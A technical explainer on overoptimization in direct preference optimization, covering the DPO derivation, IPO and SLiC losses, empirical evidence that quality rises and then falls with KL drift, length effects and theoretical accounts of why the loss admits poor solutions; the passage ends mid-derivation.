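# Overoptimization in direct preference optimization, and its remedies: reward distillation, pessimism and robust losses

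## How direct alignment works and what overoptimization means in it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices between pairs of answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and DPO raises the probability of the picked answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate scoring network and then optimizes the language model against it. DPO needs neither the scoring network nor reinforcement learning, and it became a standard tool for open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among recent users and adds that DPO is a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

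Like the method it replaced, DPO is prone to overoptimization. As training moves the model further from its starting point, its answers improve for a while, then stop improving and often get worse, even though the training loss keeps falling. Most of the proposed remedies change one particular step in DPO's derivation.

### Learning from comparisons

A language model, called a policy in this literature, assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model to reproduce good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fine-tuned model becomes the reference policy, π_ref, and researchers measure all later drift from it. Each example in the preference data consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

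Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It gives every response a number, its reward r, and sets the chance that one response beats another to the logistic function of the difference:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

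If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward is preferred about 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and about 88% when it is 2, and its chance reaches 100% only if the difference is infinite. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them.

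RLHF fits these numbers with an explicit reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Developers train it to make the observed choices likely, by minimizing −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the data. They then train the policy to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the trained policy, which is called reverse KL; forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead. The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain for each unit of drift from the reference policy, so a small β permits a lot of drift. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring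 answer. Because text is discrete, gradients cannot flow back through sampled responses, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define a new distribution that reweights the reference policy by reward:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the second term depends on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_opt.

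As a recipe this is useless, since nobody can sum over all possible responses to get Z. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Now subtract the reward of one response from the reward of another response to the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β · [log(π_opt(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π_opt(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

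The quantity in square brackets is the log-ratio gap, u. Multiplied by β it is the margin, m = βu. And β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward that a policy encodes for a single response, is the implicit reward. The Bradley-Terry model needs only reward differences, so the margin can take the place of the reward difference in the reward model's loss. Putting the policy in training where π_opt stood gives DPO's loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

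−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under the frozen reference. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of β · σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the weight is β/2. When a pair's margin reaches 1, the weight is about 0.27β.

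Dropping Z loses nothing in principle, because rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can represent every class of rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry model. In their summarization test, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF.

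RLHF, however, has two stages, so a developer can inspect a bad reward model or optimize against it only gently. In DPO, any policy is by construction the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so an error in the fitted reward is already an error in the policy.

### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which A beat B.

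With the true rewards in hand, the closed form gives the following optimal policies (KL is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

| | A | B | C | log-ratio gap u, A over B | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 10 | 0.92 |

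At β = 0.5, the weight on A is 0.4 · e² ≈ 2.96 and B and C keep 0.3 each, so Z is about 3.56. The margin is 1 in all three optimal policies because it has to equal the true reward difference. β changes how much probability has to move to produce that margin. At β = 0.1, the policy puts almost no probability on B and C, though B's true reward is only one unit lower than A's and, under Bradley-Terry, people would still pick B over A about 27% of the time.

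At β = 0.5, the implicit rewards are 0.37 for A and −0.63 for B and C. Each is lower than the true reward by β log Z, which is 0.63 here, so the differences between them are correct.

A training run does not have the true rewards. It has the comparison, and for that comparison the margin is

m = β · log[(π(A)/π(B)) / (0.4/0.3)]

DPO's loss here depends on the policy only through the ratio of A's probability to B's, so C's probability doesn't affect it. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy makes A about 9.85 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A 0.0985, B 0.01 and C the remaining 0.8915 has the same ratio, so it has the same margin and the same loss of 0.31. But its expected true reward is about 0.10, compared with 0.40 for the reference policy it started from. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes the general property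 that the objective only requires the preferred response to become more likely relative to the rejected one.

### The general form, and a trap in the notation

DPO's logistic function is one choice among many. A direct alignment algorithm is any method that trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and the best-known ones minimize the average of some convex function g of the margin:

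- DPO: g(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))
- IPO (identity preference optimization): g(m) = (m − 1)²
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration): g(m) = max(0, 1 − m)

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, introduced IPO, whose squared loss has a finite target for the margin, unlike DPO's loss. The hinge form of SLiC is a simplification, because the loss in *SLiC-HF* (2023), which applied SLiC to human preference data, also includes a cross-entropy term that keeps the model near the SFT model.

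Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Preference Optimization* why the three look so alike. Fitting rewards to comparisons is binary classification, in which the sign of the margin predicts the winner and g penalizes wrong or weak predictions. Logistic, squared and hinge losses are standard for this task, and other standard losses, such as the exponential, yield new alignment methods. Tang and colleagues require only that g slope downward at zero, so that the first training step widens the margin in the right direction. They also prove that the policy that minimizes the average of g(m) is the KL-penalized optimum for whatever reward function minimizes the same g as a reward-model loss. Choosing g therefore amounts to choosing how to infer rewards from comparisons. The proof concerns global minimizers, and they caution that real training runs may not behave like them.

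Papers scale IPO differently, so their β values can't be compared directly. Tang and colleagues use the target above, m = 1. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses the loss (m − 1/2)². *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) and Lambert use (u − 1/(2β))², which has the same minimum, m = 1/2, but multiplies the whole loss by 1/β². At β = 0.5, the target log-ratio gap is 2 under the first convention and 1 under the other two. An IPO run at β = 0.1 under the first convention therefore has the same target as a run at β = 0.05 under the others.

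### Overoptimization, with and without a reward model

The term "overoptimization" comes from RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it for the point at which optimizing a learned stand-in for the true objective starts to hurt performance on that objective. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

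Measuring overoptimization with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. On those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They tracked the gold score throughout but never used it in the optimization.

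The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with two short formulas:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The first has its peak at d = a/(2b). It also passed a real test of prediction. They settled on it using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats of KL, and it held when they went on to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. (They write b as β, but it is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

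If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, pushing the proxy score up would still raise the gold score, only by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in the gold score to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the data, so the proxy learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

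A run's KL budget is how far it has moved from the reference policy, measured in KL. In the theoretical model of *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gain over the reference policy grows at most like the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The paper also reran the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward closely tracked the square root of the log of the number of comparisons, which agrees with the dataset-size part of the bound. That square root rises by only about 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The experiments selected among samples from a fixed reference policy and trained no policy, so the result carries over to DPO by analogy at best. The paper's β is the reciprocal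 of DPO's, so larger values mean more drift from the reference.

DPO has no proxy to exploit, so it is unclear at first what overoptimization means in it. Rafailov and colleagues raised the question in the original DPO paper, where dialogue win rates fell slightly late in training, but left it open. The implicit reward cannot serve as an independent measure in place of the missing proxy score, because its average over the policy's own responses is by definition β times the KL divergence. Plotting quality against that average therefore gives the same curve as plotting it against KL, with the horizontal axis rescaled by β.

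So researchers dropped the proxy score and plotted quality against KL divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each and measured how often GPT-4 preferred their summaries to the dataset's own. Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to compare each checkpoint with a fixed baseline policy. Both groups found that quality rises and then falls as KL grows. Overoptimization still means further optimization of the training signal that leaves true quality flat or makes it worse, but in a direct alignment algorithm the training signal is the loss on the preference pairs.

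The substitution makes the evidence somewhat harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label their data, so a gap between proxy and gold can only come from the proxy's errors. People labelled the summarization data, so a falling GPT-4 win rate can reflect both overoptimization and disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers. GPT-4 is at least a reasonable judge. In the human study that accompanied the original DPO paper, it agreed with people on 67% to 70% of the comparisons involving DPO, depending on the prompt, while people agreed with each other on 65%. With the simpler prompt, however, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and length is one of the features a policy can exploit.

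KL is also an imperfect measure of how far a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gain or the same decline. KL can grow through changes that don't affect quality, and a policy's behaviour can change sharply while KL barely increases. Tracking one method as its KL grows therefore gives better evidence than comparing two methods at the same KL.

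## The evidence that quality rises and then falls

The 2024 scaling-laws paper by Rafailov and colleagues has the fullest measurements. They used the Reddit TL;DR dataset, which has about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People chose the better summary in each pair. The models were from Pythia, a family of open language models released for research, and had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the summarization task to get a reference policy. They then trained it for one epoch (a single pass over the pairs), separately for each combination of loss (DPO, IPO or SLiC) and seven values of β, for 63 runs across the three sizes.

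They saved four checkpoints during training. For each model they measured the KL divergence from the reference policy and a win rate on 256 held-out prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summary with the one in the dataset, in random order because judge models tend to favour one position.

### What the 63 runs did

Plotted against KL, the win rates of all three losses form a hump.

In runs with wide KL budgets, the win rate peaked about a quarter of the way through the epoch, then fell while KL kept growing. With 128 pairs to a batch, the peak came after about 180 gradient steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of them. (A caption in the paper's appendix links the early decline to low KL budgets instead, but this is probably a slip for low β, since the main text links it to wide ones.) At the peak, the model had not yet seen any preference pair twice, so it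 could not have been memorizing repeated examples, which is how models usually overfit.

At the same β, the 1B model drifted much further than the larger ones, and its scores were lower and began to fall almost at once. The 6.9B model was the least prone to decline.

Quality declined least with IPO among the three losses, and the 6.9B model trained with it showed little or no decline. This fits IPO's squared loss, which sets a finite target for the margin. But IPO runs also ended at lower KL than DPO and SLiC runs with the same β, so their smaller decline may be partly because they never reached KL as high as the runs that lost quality.

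A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Two checkpoints therefore have to differ by eight or nine points, or somewhat less because both answer the same prompts, before the gap is clearly more than noise. Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration once and gave no error bars, preferring to spend their compute on more configurations. A dip in any one run is therefore weak evidence, and the case for the hump depends on its recurrence across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when they switched to Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, and to Anthropic's helpfulness-harmlessness data, which consists of comparisons between chatbot replies. They ran only DPO and SLiC there, so IPO's better record comes from one dataset and one model family.

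### Fitting a curve to the hump

The fit starts from the formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, with d the square root of KL:

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

Rafailov and colleagues replaced R with the win rate and found that the same formula describes direct alignment algorithms well. The formula peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where its value is bd.

They compared it with two simpler curves. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d. The reason is probably the shape of the decline. A quadratic in KL is symmetric around its peak, so quality has to fall as fast as it rose, while the other two curves rise steeply and fall slowly. Suppose quality peaks at a KL of 10 nats:

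| Curve | Formula | Error of the fit | KL at which quality is back to its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in KL | KL · (a − b·KL) | about double | 20 nats |
| Quadratic in d | d · (a − b·d) | about the same as the next | 40 nats |
| Logarithmic in d | d · (a − b·log d) | lowest, narrowly if at all | 74 nats |

In RLHF, Gao and colleagues could distinguish the two curves in d. The win rates for direct alignment don't distinguish them, though the curves predict quite different results for a policy that has drifted far.

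There are other reasons to treat the fit as a description and not yet as a law. The formula gives zero at d = 0. That suits a reward score, which can be shifted by any constant, but a fine-tuned model already wins some of its comparisons before preference training starts, and the published formula has no term for this. Rafailov and colleagues also only fitted the runs they had, and did not test the formula's predictions as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n sampling.

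### The same hump with a consistent judge

Some of the decline could still come from GPT-4 and the human labellers having different preferences. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) removed that possibility in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by following Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human comparisons, then used it both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the results. They used four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, where users vote between two chatbots.

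They mainly compared an offline algorithm with an online one, both using the IPO loss. The offline algorithm trains on a fixed set of pairs, as direct alignment algorithms do. The online algorithm first trains a proxy preference model on those same pairs. It then repeatedly samples two new responses from the policy, uses the proxy to pick the winner, and updates the policy on the result. The two algorithms therefore differed only in where the responses came from. The policies and proxies had 770 million parameters. The group measured each checkpoint's win rate over 2,048 prompts against a strong fixed policy that they had trained online using the gold model itself.

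On all four datasets, both algorithms improved and then got worse as KL divergence grew. So a judge that disagrees with the labels does not fully explain the decline in direct alignment.

The online algorithm did better than the offline one at the same KL, and its best result was also better, by a wide margin on summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two tasks. The comparison of best results is more convincing, because KL is an unreliable basis for comparing methods. The set-up also favoured the offline algorithm, since Tang and colleagues pooled its runs over three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, but used a single set of hyperparameters for the online one.

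They then tested two explanations for why the offline algorithm lost. The first was that the online policy benefits from seeing a wider range of responses. They saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained offline on it. Training on the data in its original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. Light shuffling did no harm, but shuffling the whole dataset removed most of the advantage, except on Chat Arena. The second explanation was that the responses in the fixed data were too poor. They replaced them with pairs from the final online policies, which were very good, but the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Performance did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. Offline training seems to work best on comparisons between responses that the policy would itself produce at the time.

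Replacing the loss with simple fine-tuning on the winner of each pair left the gap between online and offline methods in place on most of the datasets, with Chat Arena again the exception. Scaling the policies up to 3 and 11 billion parameters raised peak quality and slowly narrowed the gap, but did not close it.

The two papers seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Rafailov and colleagues saw smaller models decline sooner, while Tang and colleagues found that quality peaked at similar KL for policies with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The first result is partly due to β, since the 1B Pythia model drifted further at the same β. Tang and colleagues add that KL values are not really comparable across sizes, because each size has its own reference policy.

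Their design has its own weaknesses. The policies were small even for 2024. They drew their prompts from the training split, so the win rates don't measure performance on new prompts. They estimated KL from one sampled response to each of 256 prompts, so the values on the horizontal axis are noisy.

### Loss and accuracy give no warning

A developer who could tell when quality was about to peak could stop training there. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether two quantities that training already produces, implicit reward accuracy and training loss, track the win rate. Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher, meaning that the margin is positive. It had almost no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates,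 and it vanished among models of the same size. Training loss did no better, whereas in ordinary pretraining a lower loss reliably goes with a better model.

Tang and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch between accuracy on preference pairs and response quality. Their offline policies picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of pairs. Their online policies wrote better responses, even though their accuracy was a little below 50%, no better than chance.

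A policy can have a lower DPO loss and still be worse. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares two policies over three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 under the first and 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01 under the second. The first has the lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64), but it wins slightly less often against the starting model and has drifted further from it.

Two DPO runs can have nearly the same loss but drift by very different amounts. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares two runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used different values of β, with the learning rate scaled to compensate. From the first epoch on, their validation losses (the loss on held-out pairs) never differed by more than 0.005 nats, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three to four. This is because the loss depends only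 on the margin, and a smaller β takes more drift to reach the same margin.

In the largest test of validation loss as a guide to quality, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO over a grid of learning rates and β values, and scored the results on eleven benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the best configuration in the grid and 1 the worst, the configuration with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, which is no better than a random pick would average if the scores were spread evenly. For the 0.6B model, it was the worst configuration in the grid. Comparing losses across different values of β is a little unfair, since β is part of the loss, so they also ranked learning rates within each β. The correlation with quality then ranged from −0.67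 to 0.67 depending on the model.

### Length

Response length is an easily measured feature that a policy can exploit. People somewhat prefer longer answers in TL;DR and similar datasets, and earlier work by Park and colleagues found that DPO amplifies this preference. During training, responses keep getting longer while the win rate stops improving.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the implicit reward is really about length. They sampled responses from each model to held-out prompts and regressed the log-ratio of each response on its length:

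log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = γ · length(y) + error

The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. It was much higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and higher for runs with small KL budgets than for runs with large ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that predicts the winner.

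Part of that R² arises because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response adds more terms even if the policy does not favor length. The differences in R² between models are therefore more informative than its absolute level. They are also hard to reconcile with length causing the decline in quality, because the dependence on length was strongest at small budgets and the decline comes at large ones.

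Rafailov and colleagues tested this directly by training the 2.8B model with and without a length correction that Park and colleagues had proposed for the training objective. The correction moved the curve of win rate against KL but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. The corrected model won more often after they adjusted the win rates for length, but it did worse than standard DPO at small KL budgets. Length is therefore only one of the things these models exploit.

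If the policies' summaries grew longer as the policies drifted, the GPT-4 judge's bias toward longer summaries would have raised the win rate, so this bias is more likely to have hidden part of the decline than to have caused it.

### Larger and newer models

Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters for lack of compute and left larger models to future work. Several groups have since seen quality decline in models that developers might use, mostly while studying something else. They varied the number of epochs, the learning rate or the amount of data but did not measure how quality changed with KL, so their results support the rise and fall but not any particular curve.

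Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, returned to the TL;DR task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.01. On 512 validation posts, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's. The win rate was 51.8% after one epoch of DPO, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, each give or take about a point, so the drop is far larger than the noise. There was hardly any rise before the decline, perhaps because the starting model was already a finished assistant, whereas the Pythia models had just been fine-tuned on summaries. Ordinary overfitting may account for some of the fall, since the model sees every pair four times in four epochs.

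In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) saw quality both rise and then fall in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on general chat prompts. They found that stopping training at the lowest evaluation loss missed the best checkpoint.

Mahadik and colleagues rated the models in their grid by Elo, which turns win rates into points on a common scale. At 4 billion parameters, the best configuration scored 176 points above the SFT model, which means it would win about 73% of direct comparisons. The worst scored 295 points below the best, or roughly 120 below the SFT model, and would lose to the SFT model about two times in three. The same data and loss can therefore produce a much better model than the developer started with, or a worse one. Some of that spread is luck, because they trained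 each configuration only once.

Their work also bears on whether a judge model can stand in for true quality. They scored the chat responses with two judges from different developers, a Qwen model and a Gemma model. For models of 1.7 billion parameters and up, the judges ranked the configurations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, which is a reason to be wary of judge scores for very small models. Agreement between judges can't rule out a bias that both share. The chat judges also disagreed with fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, the chat benchmarks favoured a learning rate one-fifth of the one the fixed tests favoured, so where the peak lies depends on what one counts as quality.

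*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes the same pattern in larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs in DPO training, and saw performance rise to an optimum that depended on the task, then fall with further tuning. They trained for a single epoch, so, as with the Pythia runs, repeated examples can't explain the decline.

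The largest case is anecdotal. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers used DPO to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on responses preferred by people with particular values. In one setting, with β at 0.05, the model began to end its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, so they raised β to 0.2 for that setting.

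## Why the training loss allows bad solutions

In the three-response example, a policy could move most of its probability to the untested response C without changing the DPO loss. Researchers have offered four explanations for how this freedom, or something like it, leads to worse answers in real training: the small number of comparisons, the shape of the loss, tokens left untested by the data, and the limits of the network. More than one may be right.

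### Too few comparisons

Imagine a table with one column for every possible response to every prompt. Each comparison fills one row, with +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Call this matrix Q, and let v be the list of log(π/π_ref) for all responses. Multiplying Q by v gives the log-ratio gap of every comparison, so the loss of any direct alignment algorithm is

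sum over comparisons i of g(β · (Qv)_i)

Changing v without changing Qv does not change the loss. Such changes make up the null space of Q, which is enormous. The summarization data have about 92,000 rows, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 responses of 20 tokens to a single prompt. β only rescales Qv, so the null space is the same at every β.

Rafailov and colleagues' scaling-laws paper proves that, under two conditions, the loss has infinitely many minimizers that put weight on out-of-distribution responses. The null space must contain a nonzero vector that involves only responses in the data, and every prompt must have at least one response outside the data. The proof starts from one minimizer and uses the null space to lower the probability of some response in the data. It then gives the missing probability to responses outside the data, which leaves the loss unchanged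 because their columns contain only zeros.

One example has a single prompt, three responses and two contradictory comparisons, y1 over y2 and y2 over y1. The total loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m), where m is the difference in implicit reward between y1 and y2, and it is smallest at m = 0. If the reference policy gives all three responses the same probability, any policy that makes y1 and y2 equally likely minimizes the loss. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) is one minimizer. Another is (0, 0, 1), read as the limit of policies such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), even though the third response could be gibberish.

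DPO data always satisfy the first condition, although Rafailov and colleagues describe it as the harder one to satisfy and use the contradiction to do so. If one subtracts the same constant from the log-probability of every response to a prompt that appears in the data, the two entries in each row cancel. The contradiction gives DPO's loss a minimum at a finite margin, which the loss otherwise lacks.

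The bigger weakness is that the proposition shows that bad minimizers exist, but not whether training finds them. In the example, training starts at the reference policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is itself a minimizer. The gradients of the two comparisons cancel there, so the policy would never change if every step used both.

The argument originated in robotics. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trained control policies on preferences between segments of behaviour, using a method of which DPO is a special case. It also proposed a tie-breaker, which multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that lowering both probabilities together raises the loss. With λ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the loss on one comparison is 0.88 if the policy gives both options a probability of 0.5, and 2.40 if it gives both 0.01. Without λ, the loss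 is 0.69 in both cases. Hejna and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently expressive policy would recover the optimal policy, so on this account the problem comes from finite data.

Rafailov and colleagues studied what training does in a toy decision process shaped like a tree. Each path consists of three choices among three actions (a0, a1 and a2), so there are 27 paths, and following one loosely resembles writing a three-token answer. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three paths. Then they trained it on a single preference, for a1-a1-a0 over a0-a0-a0, with DPO, IPO and SLiC at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

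All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference pair, mostly to a few of them, and the trends were similar at all three values of β. The DPO results were noisy. In one run the policy seemed to keep much of its probability on the preferred path, but three repeats at β = 0.1 were just as erratic, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions and the one a run reaches depends on chance. The paths had no true rewards, so the experiment shows that probability drifts toward untested outputs but can't show that the drift is harmful. It also used only one preference, a deliberately extreme shortage of data.

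### Margins without a limit

DPO's loss on a pair, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls toward zero as the margin m grows but never reaches it. If the data contain y_w preferred over y_l and never the reverse, increasing the margin always lowers the loss.

Fisch and colleagues analyze the DPO loss on data in which no response appears in more than one pair, using a policy with a separate parameter for each response. The margins are then independent of each other, and for any β above zero the loss is lowest when all of them are infinite. They show that the policies that reach this optimum give every rejected response probability zero and every preferred response a probability above zero, however small. The remaining probability can be distributed in any way among responses that were not rejected. In their account, β can slow the approach to such a solution but can't change the end point.

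The example with responses A, B and C, where the data contain only A over B, has room for both a good and a terrible solution. Here β is 0.5, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0:

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin | DPO loss | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Optimal for the true rewards | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Low loss, mass on A | 0.995 | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.995 |
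| Low loss, mass on C | 0.01 | 0.0000003 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

The last two policies have the same near-perfect loss. Both also overstate the preference for A. A margin of 5 implies people would pick A over B more than 99% of the time, but the true figure is 73%.

Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, because preference datasets usually have one label per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. Their point about labels is good. If a hundred people had compared A and B and 73 had chosen A, the loss would be lowest at a margin of about 1.

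However, training approaches infinite margins slowly. With one parameter per response and plain gradient descent, the time to reach a margin of m is proportional to m + e^m − 1. A margin of 5 takes about 56 times as long as a margin of 1, and a margin of 10 about 8,000 times as long. The Pythia models lost quality within a single epoch, long before the infinite-margin limit could matter.

Gradient descent doesn't reach the terrible solution here either. Each step raises A's parameter, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, it reaches the solution in the third row of the table, where A has nearly all the probability. Something other than these updates has to push the probability toward C.

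Shared parameters can do that, as Fisch and colleagues show with a bag-of-words model, which draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and ignores word order. Suppose that it has a vocabulary of five words, all equally likely at first, and that people prefer "please call the office" to "please call the shop". The two answers differ in one word, so each DPO step makes "office" more likely and "shop" less likely, everywhere in the answer. At β = 1 this happens:

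| Log-ratio gap u | DPO loss | Preferred answer | "office office office office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.0022 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0000003 | 0.92 |

The loss decreases with each row of the table, but the probability of the preferred answer rises a little and then collapses. The model ends up repeating the word that best distinguishes the two answers.

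Fisch and colleagues prove that, for any preferred and rejected answers of equal length, an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability never increases during training. They also prove that the string repeating the token that most distinguishes the two answers becomes steadily more likely relative to the preferred answer. The preferred answer's relative probability falls faster when the two answers are similar. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because the model may already be overoptimized on pairs that differ in one word while still underfitting pairs that differ a lot.

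A real language model accounts for word order, so it would not usually collapse this crudely. But it also shares parameters between answers, which is the property the bag-of-words model isolates. By the same analysis, probability in the tree process would move to a1-a1-a1, a path that appeared in no demonstration or preference.

### Values of untested tokens

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one choice, though a model writes one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again at the level of tokens, using the language of reinforcement learning. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action a is the next token. The value Q(s, a) is the total that the best policy can expect after choosing a, counting both reward and the cost of drifting from the reference policy. V(s) is the corresponding value before the choice. In the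 "soft" version of this theory, which suits a KL penalty,

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β)

A language model already turns its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities with a formula of this shape. The logits multiplied by β can therefore serve as Q-values, and for any language model they are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Preference training changes that reward.

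The Q-values of one step depend on the value of the next through the Bellman equation:

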